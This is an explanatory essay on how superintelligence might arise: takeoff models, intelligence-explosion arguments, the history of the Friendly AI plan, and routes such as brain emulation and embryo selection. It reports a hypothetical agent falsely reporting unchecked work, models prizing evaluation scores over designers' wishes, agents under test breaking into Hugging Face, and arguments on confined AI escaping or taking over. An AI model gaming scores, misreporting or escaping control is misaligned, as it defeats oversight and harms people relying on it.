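# Paths to superintelligence and the risk of mistaken strategy in AI development

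## Superintelligence and the decisions its developers face

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. No existing system meets that definition. Arguments about how such a system might arise, and how fast, go back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off runaway improvement. A related concern is that the people, and increasingly the AI systems, who make decisions during development may gain the power to build faster than they gain the ability to judge what to build, when to trust it and when to stop. Fast progress makes this problem worse because it leaves less time to discover mistakes.

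An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that is less capable than a superintelligence but can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Where to draw these lines is partly convention. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), places AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It defines superintelligence as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology. This is more demanding than Bostrom's definition, which does not mention organisations. Both definitions of superintelligence exclude AlphaGo, the program that outplays every human at the board game Go, because it does only one thing. Progress toward either level can be uneven. Current models already beat people at many tasks and fail at others, so the first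 system to deserve the name AGI would be superhuman in much of what it did.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which might take months if it is fast or decades if it is slow. The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then contributes more to the next round. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* used the term only for a system that designs its own successor with no human involved, while OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used it for any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. The broader definition is more useful because people may stay involved long after AI has taken over much of the work.

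An intelligence explosion is a rapid escalation of AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement, but self-improvement does not guarantee one. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divided the self-improvement loop into three stages. More capable models supply more research labour. More labour raises the total research effort, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it back. More effort produces more capable models, by an amount that depends on how hard the next improvements are to find. Progress keeps accelerating only if the whole loop is strong enough, and one weak stage can prevent this. A company could therefore automate all of its research and make progress two or three times as fast without an explosion, though Davidson added that society could not handle even that speed-up.

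### How current AI is made

Today's leading systems are neural networks, very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Programmers write the code that defines the network and the procedure that adjusts the weights, but they don't write the weights themselves. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, using much of the internet and other data, and the procedure nudges the weights each time in the direction that would have reduced the error. In post-training, developers use reinforcement learning, or training by reward. They set the network tasks, score its answers, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains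 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to show, as in choosing a new research direction. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found the clearest acceleration in coding and mathematics and warned that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up.

The result is a program that its developers can copy exactly but cannot interpret. Genewein and colleagues call full knowledge of an AI's code perhaps its most distinctive characteristic, which is right in the sense that a developer can inspect every instruction and weight. But the instructions are mostly multiplication and addition, and they are the same for a model that helps its users as for one that deceives them. The two models differ in the combined effect of their weights, which are not labeled, and no line in either file states a goal.

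Researchers can probe a network's interior, with partial success so far. Mostly they infer aims from conduct, and the same conduct can fit several aims. Suppose a model earned high scores throughout its training. It may have acquired the aim its developers wanted, or it may have acquired the aim of getting high scores. As long as the scoring is accurate, both aims produce the same answers, and the developers learn which one they have only when the scoring fails. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend. (The "or" hides a further difficulty, since the developers and humanity may not intend the same thing.)

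### Steady growth and accelerating growth

Much of the dispute about takeoff concerns the difference between two kinds of growth. In exponential growth, a quantity doubles in a fixed time. The length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, is another example. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for hardware per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold rise each year. A decade at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. Capability may grow more slowly. If each equal step in ability requires ten times the effective compute of the last, exponential growth in effective compute produces only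 linear progress.

In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. For example, two quantities might both start at 1 and double in the first twelve months. The first grows exponentially, so it keeps doubling every twelve months, while the second takes six months to double again, then three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before.

| Months from the start | Fixed doubling time | Doubling time that halves |
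|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 21 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 22.5 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 23.25 | 3.8 | 32 |
| 24 | 4 | no finite value |

The intervals 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on add up to 24 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. This growth is hyperbolic. Exponential growth has a rate proportional to the quantity *x* itself, d*x*/d*t* = *rx*, while hyperbolic growth has a rate proportional to *x*², d*x*/d*t* = *kx*². The right-hand column follows *x* = 24/(24 − *t*), with *t* in months. Recursive self-improvement could produce something like this, because the AI systems that the research produces also do the research.

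No real quantity becomes infinite. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions, such as limits on energy, chips and the time experiments take, to bend any such curve into an S shape long before the singular date. Where the curve for AI research would bend is unknown. The singular date also depends heavily on how quickly the doublings shorten. If each took nine-tenths as long as the last, rather than half, the runaway in the table would come after ten years instead of two.

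In practice, a developer who had to act on noisy measurements at month ten could not tell which curve the company was on. During the first twelve months the two columns never differ by more than about 6 percent, and the accelerating quantity is the lower of the two. About a year after those measurements, one quantity would be more than four times the other.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI models now do some work that no person had managed. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that, before their release on 9 November, these models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. They had also taken 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal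 version of Claude. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof the next day. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

AI also contributes to AI research, though how much varies by task and company. At OpenAI, agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)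 concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI. Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own models.

AI models have done worse on tasks that call for judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's tests of public models on skills that matter for AI research. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

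### What a developer has to judge

A mistaken strategy is a plan that its makers expect to be safe or beneficial but that raises the chance of catastrophe because they misjudge the system, the speed of progress or other actors. The term does not cover malice or bad luck, so a company that understood its odds correctly and lost did not have a mistaken strategy. Success at alignment would not remove the danger, because a system that does exactly what its developers intend will also carry out their bad plan. Avoiding such mistakes requires strategic competence, which is the ability of people or AI systems to choose well among high-level plans when feedback is rare and errors may be irreversible. For a developer of advanced AI, this competence depends largely on four judgements.

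The speed of capability growth determines how much time developers have to carry out a plan, and experienced people misjudge it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one forecaster's error. At the time of the forecast, the best model could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person about five hours. The forecaster's median guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, which was already above the long-run trend. A month later a new model reached roughly 12 hours, so more than half of the doublings forecast for the year had already happened, though the forecaster did not take the figure of 12 literally. METR's team also had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic before it investigated, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

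Developers can also err by expecting AI to advance faster than it does. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argued that influential forecasts are far ahead of what OpenAI and Google observe when their staff use AI on real work, and that the gap is widening. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz sensibly concluded that, given this kind of uncertainty, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 may allow, or if it assumes the decisive events will come in 2027 and has no fallback.

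An AI system that behaves well in tests may not behave well in use. A company might give a coding agent a thousand repair jobs, each with an automatic check, and conclude that the agent is honest because it reports its work truthfully every time. In use, the agent might then meet a job that nothing checks and report a repair it never made. The tests would have been accurate, but the company would have been wrong to assume that their result applied to conditions they did not cover. Something similar has already happened on a larger scale. Mother Jones described a tendency in leading models to put a good score on an evaluation ahead of their designers' wishes. Its main example was the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

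A developer also sees only part of its rivals' intentions and progress. If a company cuts two months of safety testing because it expects a competitor to launch first, and the competitor turns out to have stalled, the company has taken on the extra risk for nothing. Such mistakes are easy to make when the most important models are unreleased. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a reasonable precaution, but it also leaves everyone else guessing about Anthropic. Public statements help a little. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary global slowdown, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Donald Trump disagreed. A company deciding whether to slow down would still have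 to guess how much of that support would last once a rival launched its next model.

Finally, the developer has to judge which steps it can reverse. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. If it publishes the weights and researchers later discover a dangerous use, it can delete its own file but not the copies other people have downloaded. Many steps are less clear-cut. A company can easily withdraw a hosted model while few people rely on it, but once hospitals and banks have built their software around the model, the company may not dare to switch it off, even though it still can.

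## The first arguments and the first plans, 1965–2013

The first people to argue about runaway AI did so before they had any models to release or withdraw. They reasoned from definitions and trends in computing, and some made plans based on their conclusions.

### Machines that design machines

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should, at some stage, expect them to take control. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, lists this among the precursors of the intelligence explosion. Good supplied a specific mechanism. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The rest of the argument is short:

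1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the first one, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The better machine can do the same, and so can its successor, which produces an intelligence explosion.

The argument depends on the second step. A machine that surpassed people at medicine, law and chess but not at engineering would be very valuable, but machines would still improve only as fast as human engineers could improve them. Once the machine is also the better engineer, each improvement speeds up the search for the next. Good left the fourth step implicit. The philosopher David Chalmers made it explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). This step needs to be stated because a machine that beats every human designer may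 still be unable to improve on its own design.

These steps don't establish how large or how fast the improvements would be. "Better" could mean 1 percent better after ten years of work. The definition also compares the machine with individual people, but thousands of people design computers together, so a machine could surpass the best engineer and still make slower progress than the industry.

B. V. Bowden had objected that nobody would build a machine as clever as a person, since people are cheaper to make. Good replied that if such a machine were possible, one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. If that guess is wrong, machines might stay near human level for a long time.

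The paper also proposes a strategy in its opening sentence, which states that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good called this machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This plan relies on safety advice from the machine whose safety is in doubt. People could trust the advice only if the machine were already docile, in which case they would hardly need it. Good had already written in 1959 that the result might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

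### Doublings that take less and less time

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff tried to work out how fast AI would advance. He distinguished a machine roughly equal to one human scientist from a set of machines equal to the whole computer science community, which he put at several thousand creative people. The interesting growth starts at the second point, when artificial researchers contribute as much as human ones to making computers cheaper.

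The model has three quantities. The size of the research community, people and machines together, is *c*, and it starts at 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is *x*, which also starts at 1. Yearly spending on artificial researchers is *R*. Two equations connect them:

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

According to the first equation, spending adds researchers, and adds more of them when computing is cheap. According to the second, a larger community makes computing cheaper at a faster rate. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size would double *x* every four years, roughly the rate in 1985. Combining the equations to remove *x* gives

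d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

The square of *c* makes this growth hyperbolic, so *c* becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive spending. If one year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community (*R* = 1), this happens in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth about twenty-one and a half. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore lengthens the wait less than fivefold, so in this model even a poorly funded project reaches runaway growth.

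Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985 and that the price would fall a thousandfold in forty years. Ten thousand such machines would then cost 100 million dollars in 2025. If ten million dollars a year were spent from then on, his equations would reach infinity about eleven years later. He took this as a sign that the equations break down, and instead estimated growth of at least a hundredfold over those years. He also warned that the projection depended on computing costs continuing to fall, which had so far required radically new inventions such as the transistor.

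In a simpler version that has become better known, the artificial researchers get faster instead of more numerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, gave this version in a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) presents it as a toy model drawn from Solomonoff. Suppose that every two years of research doubles the speed of computer chips, and that AI systems running on those chips do all the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of work in one calendar year, the next in six months, and the next in three. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in hyperbolic growth, and here the times add up to four years.

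Ord points out that the toy model omits several constraints on chip progress. Each doubling of chip speed has historically needed more researchers than the last, partly because the easy ideas are found first and partly because researchers duplicate one another's work. Each doubling has also needed more capital. Physics limits how far chips can improve, and factories need time to produce each new generation.

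Any of these can change the answer completely. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, the researchers' extra speed only offsets the extra work, and every doubling takes two years, as it did before AI. Suppose instead that the research stays equally hard, but each new generation of chips also takes three months to manufacture, however fast its designers think. The doublings then take 2.25 years, 1.25, 0.75 and so on, approaching one every three months. That is still sixteenfold growth a year, but it never becomes infinite.

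Ord showed that, in general, growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if the generation time, the time that one round of improvement takes, falls toward zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit before that date. Halving the time at every round is more than enough. The roboticist Hans Moravec had noticed that the total time is still finite if speed grows with the square of the generation number, so that the tenth generation of machines is a hundred times as fast as the first, but not if speed grows only in proportion to that number, so that the tenth is ten times as fast. Since nobody expects real generation times to approach zero, the practical question is how short they can get. Economists and AI researchers have tried to model this with data only since about 2017.

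Speed also differs from intelligence. Chalmers treats a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion as logically independent, though each would help the other. A person who thinks a thousand times faster gets through much more work but may never have an idea that was beyond them at normal speed. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, doubted that a thousand years of a dog's experience, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. Solomonoff's artificial scientists are as good as human ones, so his model describes having many more scientists. Whether they could then build something of a different order of intelligence is a separate question.

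### One system or many

Vinge described four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. People might build a superhumanly intelligent computer. A large network of computers, together with its users, might become a superhuman entity. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a forecast he based mainly on the steady improvement of hardware. Bostrom later listed many of the same routes.

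Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building AI from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in people. He recommended research on teams of people and computers, including teams that play in chess tournaments. His routes also differ in who ends up with the new ability. A network that becomes intelligent along with its users has no single owner, whereas one laboratory could build a single machine and keep it.

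Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this difference online in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. Yudkowsky thought that one AI system could leap ahead of everyone else by rewriting its own code, using each gain in ability to find the next. Because it would be improving itself, it would not need to share its gains or wait for anyone, so a small project might overtake the rest of the world before others could respond. Hanson expected a more gradual process in which many systems improved together. He thought that ability comes mostly from many modest innovations and that no group makes more than a small share of them, so groups that buy, sell and copy improvements would outgrow one that tries to invent everything alone.

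If a laboratory produced 1 percent of the world's improvements in AI while the other developers traded theirs freely, it would have to become 99 times as productive to match their progress on its own work alone. It would also have to do this before they sped up. Yudkowsky believed that self-improvement could compound quickly enough to make this possible. Hanson thought such a jump would be very unlike the way innovation normally works. Their disagreement depends a good deal on whether an improvement made for one system works in another. A better chip helps anyone who can buy it, but a change to one program's peculiar internal design may help only that program.

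The debate did not settle the matter, since there were no self-improving systems to measure. Yudkowsky returned to it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and recast it as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He called this question an open problem.

Planning depends heavily on whether one system leaps ahead or many advance together. If one leaps ahead, its aims may determine everything that follows, so the most valuable preparation is to get those aims right. If many advance together, no single system matters as much, and people can rely more on laws, trade and rivals' ability to restrain each other.

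### What could stop an explosion

Chalmers set out the case for an intelligence explosion in steps, so that an opponent would have to say which one was wrong. He used "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the best human minds as they are beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each claim holds only if there are no "defeaters", his term for anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

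Chalmers argued that there will be AI because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should manage it faster. The move from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the AI. If they use a method they can easily improve, which Chalmers calls "extendible", better AI will soon follow. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. An exact copy of a human brain in software might not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning is a better candidate, since its users can improve the algorithm or train for longer.

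The step to AI++ comes from Good. Chalmers pointed out that it assumes what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if a 10 percent gain makes possible a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the gains continue forever but never total more than about 21 percent. Chalmers considered such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, though he thought the opposite more likely. He noted that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance.

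An explosion could also happen in the wrong ability. Chalmers restated the argument without the word "intelligence" by supposing that some ability, perhaps programming, amplifies itself. Other abilities then improve only to the extent that they correlate with it. Chalmers regarded the strength of such correlations as an open question, though he expected the ability to calculate to follow intelligence fairly closely, and wisdom perhaps less so. I. J. Good's argument gives no reason to think that the ability to choose what to build would improve too. A programme of self-improvement could therefore produce superb engineers with no better judgement about which machines to make.

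He thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was that people or machines would choose not to proceed, but his own anecdote suggests that people would proceed. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

The dates predicted alongside these arguments were wrong. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before the end of the twentieth century, and Yudkowsky's 1996 essay predicted a singularity by 2021. This does not refute the mechanism, which concerns what happens after machines become good designers, not when they will.

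### Building a Friendly AI first

By the 1990s several writers had moved from forecasting superintelligence to asking what to do about it. Vinge doubted that superhuman machines could be controlled. He argued that laws against them would fail because the economic and military advantages were so great that a ban would only ensure that someone else got them first. He thought confinement would fail too, because a machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have the equivalent of more than 2,700 years each day to think of helpful advice that would also set it free. He expected competition to favour machines without strict built-in rules, since such rules would make a machine less capable. The arguments about laws and rules both assume that rivals cannot hold one another to an agreement.

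Solomonoff was more worried about people's judgement. He compared the coming inventions to relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers all arriving in a single year. People had taken decades to consider what to do with nuclear energy and, in his opinion, had still done badly. He proposed that intelligent machines explain each new technology, that people refuse to use any they could not understand, and that the machines predict the results of social decisions. He noted that publishing a forecast can change what happens, and that whoever asks the question can unintentionally bias the answer. He was also not sure that people would use even good predictions wisely.

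Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, intending the institute itself to build safe advanced AI. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, he then expected by default that the first self-modifying AI to surpass people would have, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power. No rival could check it, so the outcome would depend on what it chose to do. Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI whose actions are on the whole beneficial to humanity and generally benevolent.

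The plan to build a friendly superintelligence before anyone builds an unfriendly one follows from the earlier arguments if all of them hold. If an intelligence explosion is coming, a single system will leap ahead, and neither bans nor confinement will work, then somebody will build the system that decides the future, and it should be somebody who has made it friendly. In a statement of its aims, the Singularity Institute said the danger was indifference rather than malice, since human survival requires scarce resources for which an AI might have other uses.

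Deciding what goals a friendly machine should have is a large problem in itself. Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, which Burden describes as a design philosophy rather than a blueprint. The AI would carry out what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and would act only where those improved wishes agree. Burden notes that this leaves open how much agreement is enough. The approach also requires a small team to define human good correctly before a competitor finishes, with no chance to correct the definition afterwards.

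The plan involved secrecy. Yudkowsky and a few colleagues worked on the technical problems between 2005 and 2007 and published almost none of the results, partly because they did not want to speed up AI in general before making it safer. This was consistent with their beliefs, but outsiders could check little of the work. Over time the institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stopped trying to build or hasten advanced AI and concentrated on the safety problems, though Burden could not establish exactly when. Yudkowsky has since called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

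### Which way to nudge the future

Luke Muehlhauser became the institute's executive director in 2011. He and Anna Salamon distinguished a controlled intelligence explosion from an uncontrolled one and looked for ways to make the controlled kind more likely (Muehlhauser and Salamon 2012). In 2012 Muehlhauser also began a series of posts on strategy. Its central question, taken from the cryptographer and decision theorist Wei Dai, was in what direction people should nudge the future to get the best chance of a good outcome. The series moved away from the original plan by treating a Friendly AI as one option among several, alongside others such as slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, reducing the risk of an arms race, and improving people's reasoning.

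Muehlhauser cared so much about strategy because nobody can run several intelligence explosions and keep the approach that works best. People have to predict the effects of a plan they will carry out only once. Wei Dai suggested that those who come up with strategic insights might leave it to others to maintain the overall picture, because a person who does both will tend to give too much weight to their own ideas.

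In the discussion that followed, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, doubted that anyone could complete a Friendly AI in time. He wanted developers who were going to build AI anyway to build an oracle, a system confined to answering questions, which people could then use to experiment and perhaps to design something friendlier. Wei Dai replied that an oracle would be much easier to turn into a dangerous agent than into a Friendly AI, since it gives little obvious help with ethics. He argued that once the method spread, someone would fail to contain an oracle or would deliberately let it act on its own. Armstrong thought that an oracle would at least convince people that superintelligence was possible while there was still time to take precautions, and both positions depended on how long that time would last.

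Another participant argued that the Friendly AI plan might be worse than doing nothing. An AI with no interest in people might kill them, but one built to care about people that got it slightly wrong might keep them alive in terrible conditions. Wei Dai thought it too early to decide, and said that an organisation not too attached to one plan would be best placed to change course. Muehlhauser answered that he was not committed to Friendly AI, and certainly not to having nine researchers build it in a basement.

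More than a decade later, Wei Dai accused Yudkowsky of leaving the field with harmful founder effects, early habits that persist because the first influential people happened to have them. One was the belief that the main plan should be to race to build a Friendly AI before someone built an unfriendly one. An alignment researcher strongly disagreed and defended the race, adding that people could try to ban unfriendly AI at the same time. A critic answered that even if a friendly system has to come first, that does not mean one's own group should hurry to build it. He compared this to OpenAI, which he thought had drifted from ensuring that AGI benefits everyone to being the company that builds it.

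The defender replied that racing to solve alignment is different from racing to build superintelligence and hoping for the best. She said she was trying to reach a solution as fast as possible, with anyone's help, whereas OpenAI was trying to get there before other people. She argued that regulation could gain time but that the final solution would have to be technical. Her distinction is a good one, but it fits her own work better than MIRI's history. The critic accepted that she had not made OpenAI's mistake but pointed out that MIRI had kept its research closed, had trusted no one else to build superintelligence, and had planned a final act that would probably have disempowered some governments.

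Yudkowsky had also narrowed his own goal before this exchange. He had come to think a full Friendly AI was too difficult, and turned to the idea of a more limited system that could do one decisive thing, such as enforce a lasting ban on dangerous AI without killing everyone. This system would require much less agreement about human values, but it would still give a small group great power over everyone else.

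Wei Dai's other complaints concerned philosophy. He thought that Yudkowsky's influence had made decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, too central, and had led alignment researchers to expect that they could settle deep philosophical problems themselves along the way. He compared AI companies with almost no professional philosophers on staff to a company trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. The researcher who had defended the race answered that academic philosophers had lacked the right tools and that theoretical computer science now makes many of the old problems tractable. She also warned that endless doubt would prevent any progress. But if Wei Dai is right about how hard the problems are, winning the race would not have been enough, because the winners could have built a machine that faithfully acted on their philosophical mistakes.

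## Routes to superintelligence, from Bostrom's list of 2014 to 2026

The Friendly AI plan assumed that the first superintelligence would be a designed computer program. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated this as one of five possible routes. The others were copying a human brain into software, improving human brains biologically, connecting brains to computers, and organising people into more capable networks. He took the number of routes as a reason to be confident that people would eventually reach superintelligence. *SRG 4*, the notes of an online group that read the book in 2014, records a participant's objection that there are few real routes and that they are not independent. If five independent routes each had a 50 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 97 percent. With only two routes, it would be 75 percent, or lower if both depended on the same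 advances in computing.

Bostrom also thought that the route might matter a great deal even if every route led to similar abilities. Some routes give more warning than others, and some require the people involved to understand what they are making.

### Artificial intelligence

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Bostrom described several ways to build AI. Programmers might borrow a few principles from the brain without copying its biological details, work out the principles of intelligence mathematically, or use huge amounts of computing power to search for a program that works, without fully understanding why it does. He preferred the mathematical approach because it was the most likely to force programmers to understand their own system. Ideally, they would prove theorems about how it would behave as it became more intelligent.

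AI developers have mostly taken the approaches Bostrom liked least. They use vast computing power to train neural networks, which are loosely based on the brain, and cannot interpret the result. AI is the only one of the five routes that has come close to human ability across many kinds of work, but nobody can prove the theorems he wanted about any leading model.

The most extreme brute-force method would be to rerun evolution on a computer until it produced intelligence. Bostrom roughly estimated that this would require too much computing power to be practical for about a century, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the same group's notes on AI and brain emulation. One participant thought the computing power needed might be many orders of magnitude lower. Evolution tries random changes and keeps those that help, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks,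 works out how to adjust every weight at once. The participant guessed that this difference alone could make the search ten billion times faster. Developers have since relied on gradient descent, and they also had a shortcut that evolution lacked: billions of pages written by people who were already intelligent.

Bostrom had no strong opinion about timing. He cited a survey in which leading researchers gave a 50 percent chance that by 2050 machines could do most human professions as well as a typical person, and he warned that the true date could be much earlier or much later.

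### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain instead of designing a mind. In Bostrom's description, technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan them with an array of microscopes. Software would trace the neurons and their connections in the images. Researchers would combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a powerful computer.

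The route therefore needs three technologies: scanning, translation of the scans into a working model, and enough computing power to run it. Bostrom thought that steady progress could deliver all three by very roughly the middle of the century, without a new theory of intelligence, but the physicist Richard Jones argued that an emulation would have to simulate individual molecules, which would make the project infeasible. A survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Among participants at AGI conferences, 46 percent included brain emulation, but none of the most-cited AI researchers who replied did.

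How much warning people get depends on which technology matures last. If computing power matures last, researchers can first run small or slow emulations, and everyone else can see what is coming. If scanning matures last, computers may already be fast enough to run many copies of the first successfully scanned brain. Bostrom also expected that attempts at emulation would probably produce brain-inspired AI before a faithful copy of a person.

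Researchers are still far from emulating a human brain. In 2024 scientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of how each neuron responds to its inputs. Biologists mapped the connections among the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* long before Bostrom wrote his list, but they are still working out how to simulate the animal faithfully.

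### Biological enhancement

Bostrom expected only modest gains from better nutrition, but he thought genetic technology might produce a population whose average member was more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, analysed embryo selection as one way to start. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, so a clinic could test the genes of each and implant the one predicted to grow into the most intelligent child.

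The possible IQ gain from embryo selection depends on how much siblings differ. Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points between embryos of the same parents, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of ten embryos would average about 11.5 points more than a randomly chosen one.

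| Embryos to choose from | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of embryos adds less than the one before, because additional embryos are less likely to beat the best so far, and those that do beat it by a smaller margin.

These figures assume a perfect genetic test. If its predictions correlated at only 0.5 with the real genetic differences, the gains would halve. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, put the upper limit at 9 points from ten embryos and the gain from the best test then available at about 3. Patients typically have about five embryos, and the best one may not survive storage or may fail to implant. After allowing for such losses in two groups of patients, the analysis estimated gains of 0.39 and 0.68 of a point. *Science fictions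 are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gave a more generous estimate of 6 points from ten embryos, but noted that one person's scores on two tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

Parents can already buy such predictions. *How to Make Superbabies* describes a startup, Heliospect, that quietly began offering them to couples using IVF. A gain of this size does not lead to superintelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years.

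They saw much more potential in iterated embryo selection, which would fit many generations of selection into a few years:

1. Researchers test a group of embryos and choose those with the most favourable genes.
2. They take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, in six months or less.
3. They combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. They repeat the cycle until the changes are large.

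If every round added as much as the first, ten rounds would add 115 points in about five years. The real total would be lower, because selection uses up the genetic variation it depends on. The project would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them. The main technical obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. *Iterated embryo selection*, an Effective Altruism Forum article, gives 2033 as forecasters' median date for the first birth from such cells, and reports polls in which 13 to 28 percent of the public approved of testing embryos for intelligence.

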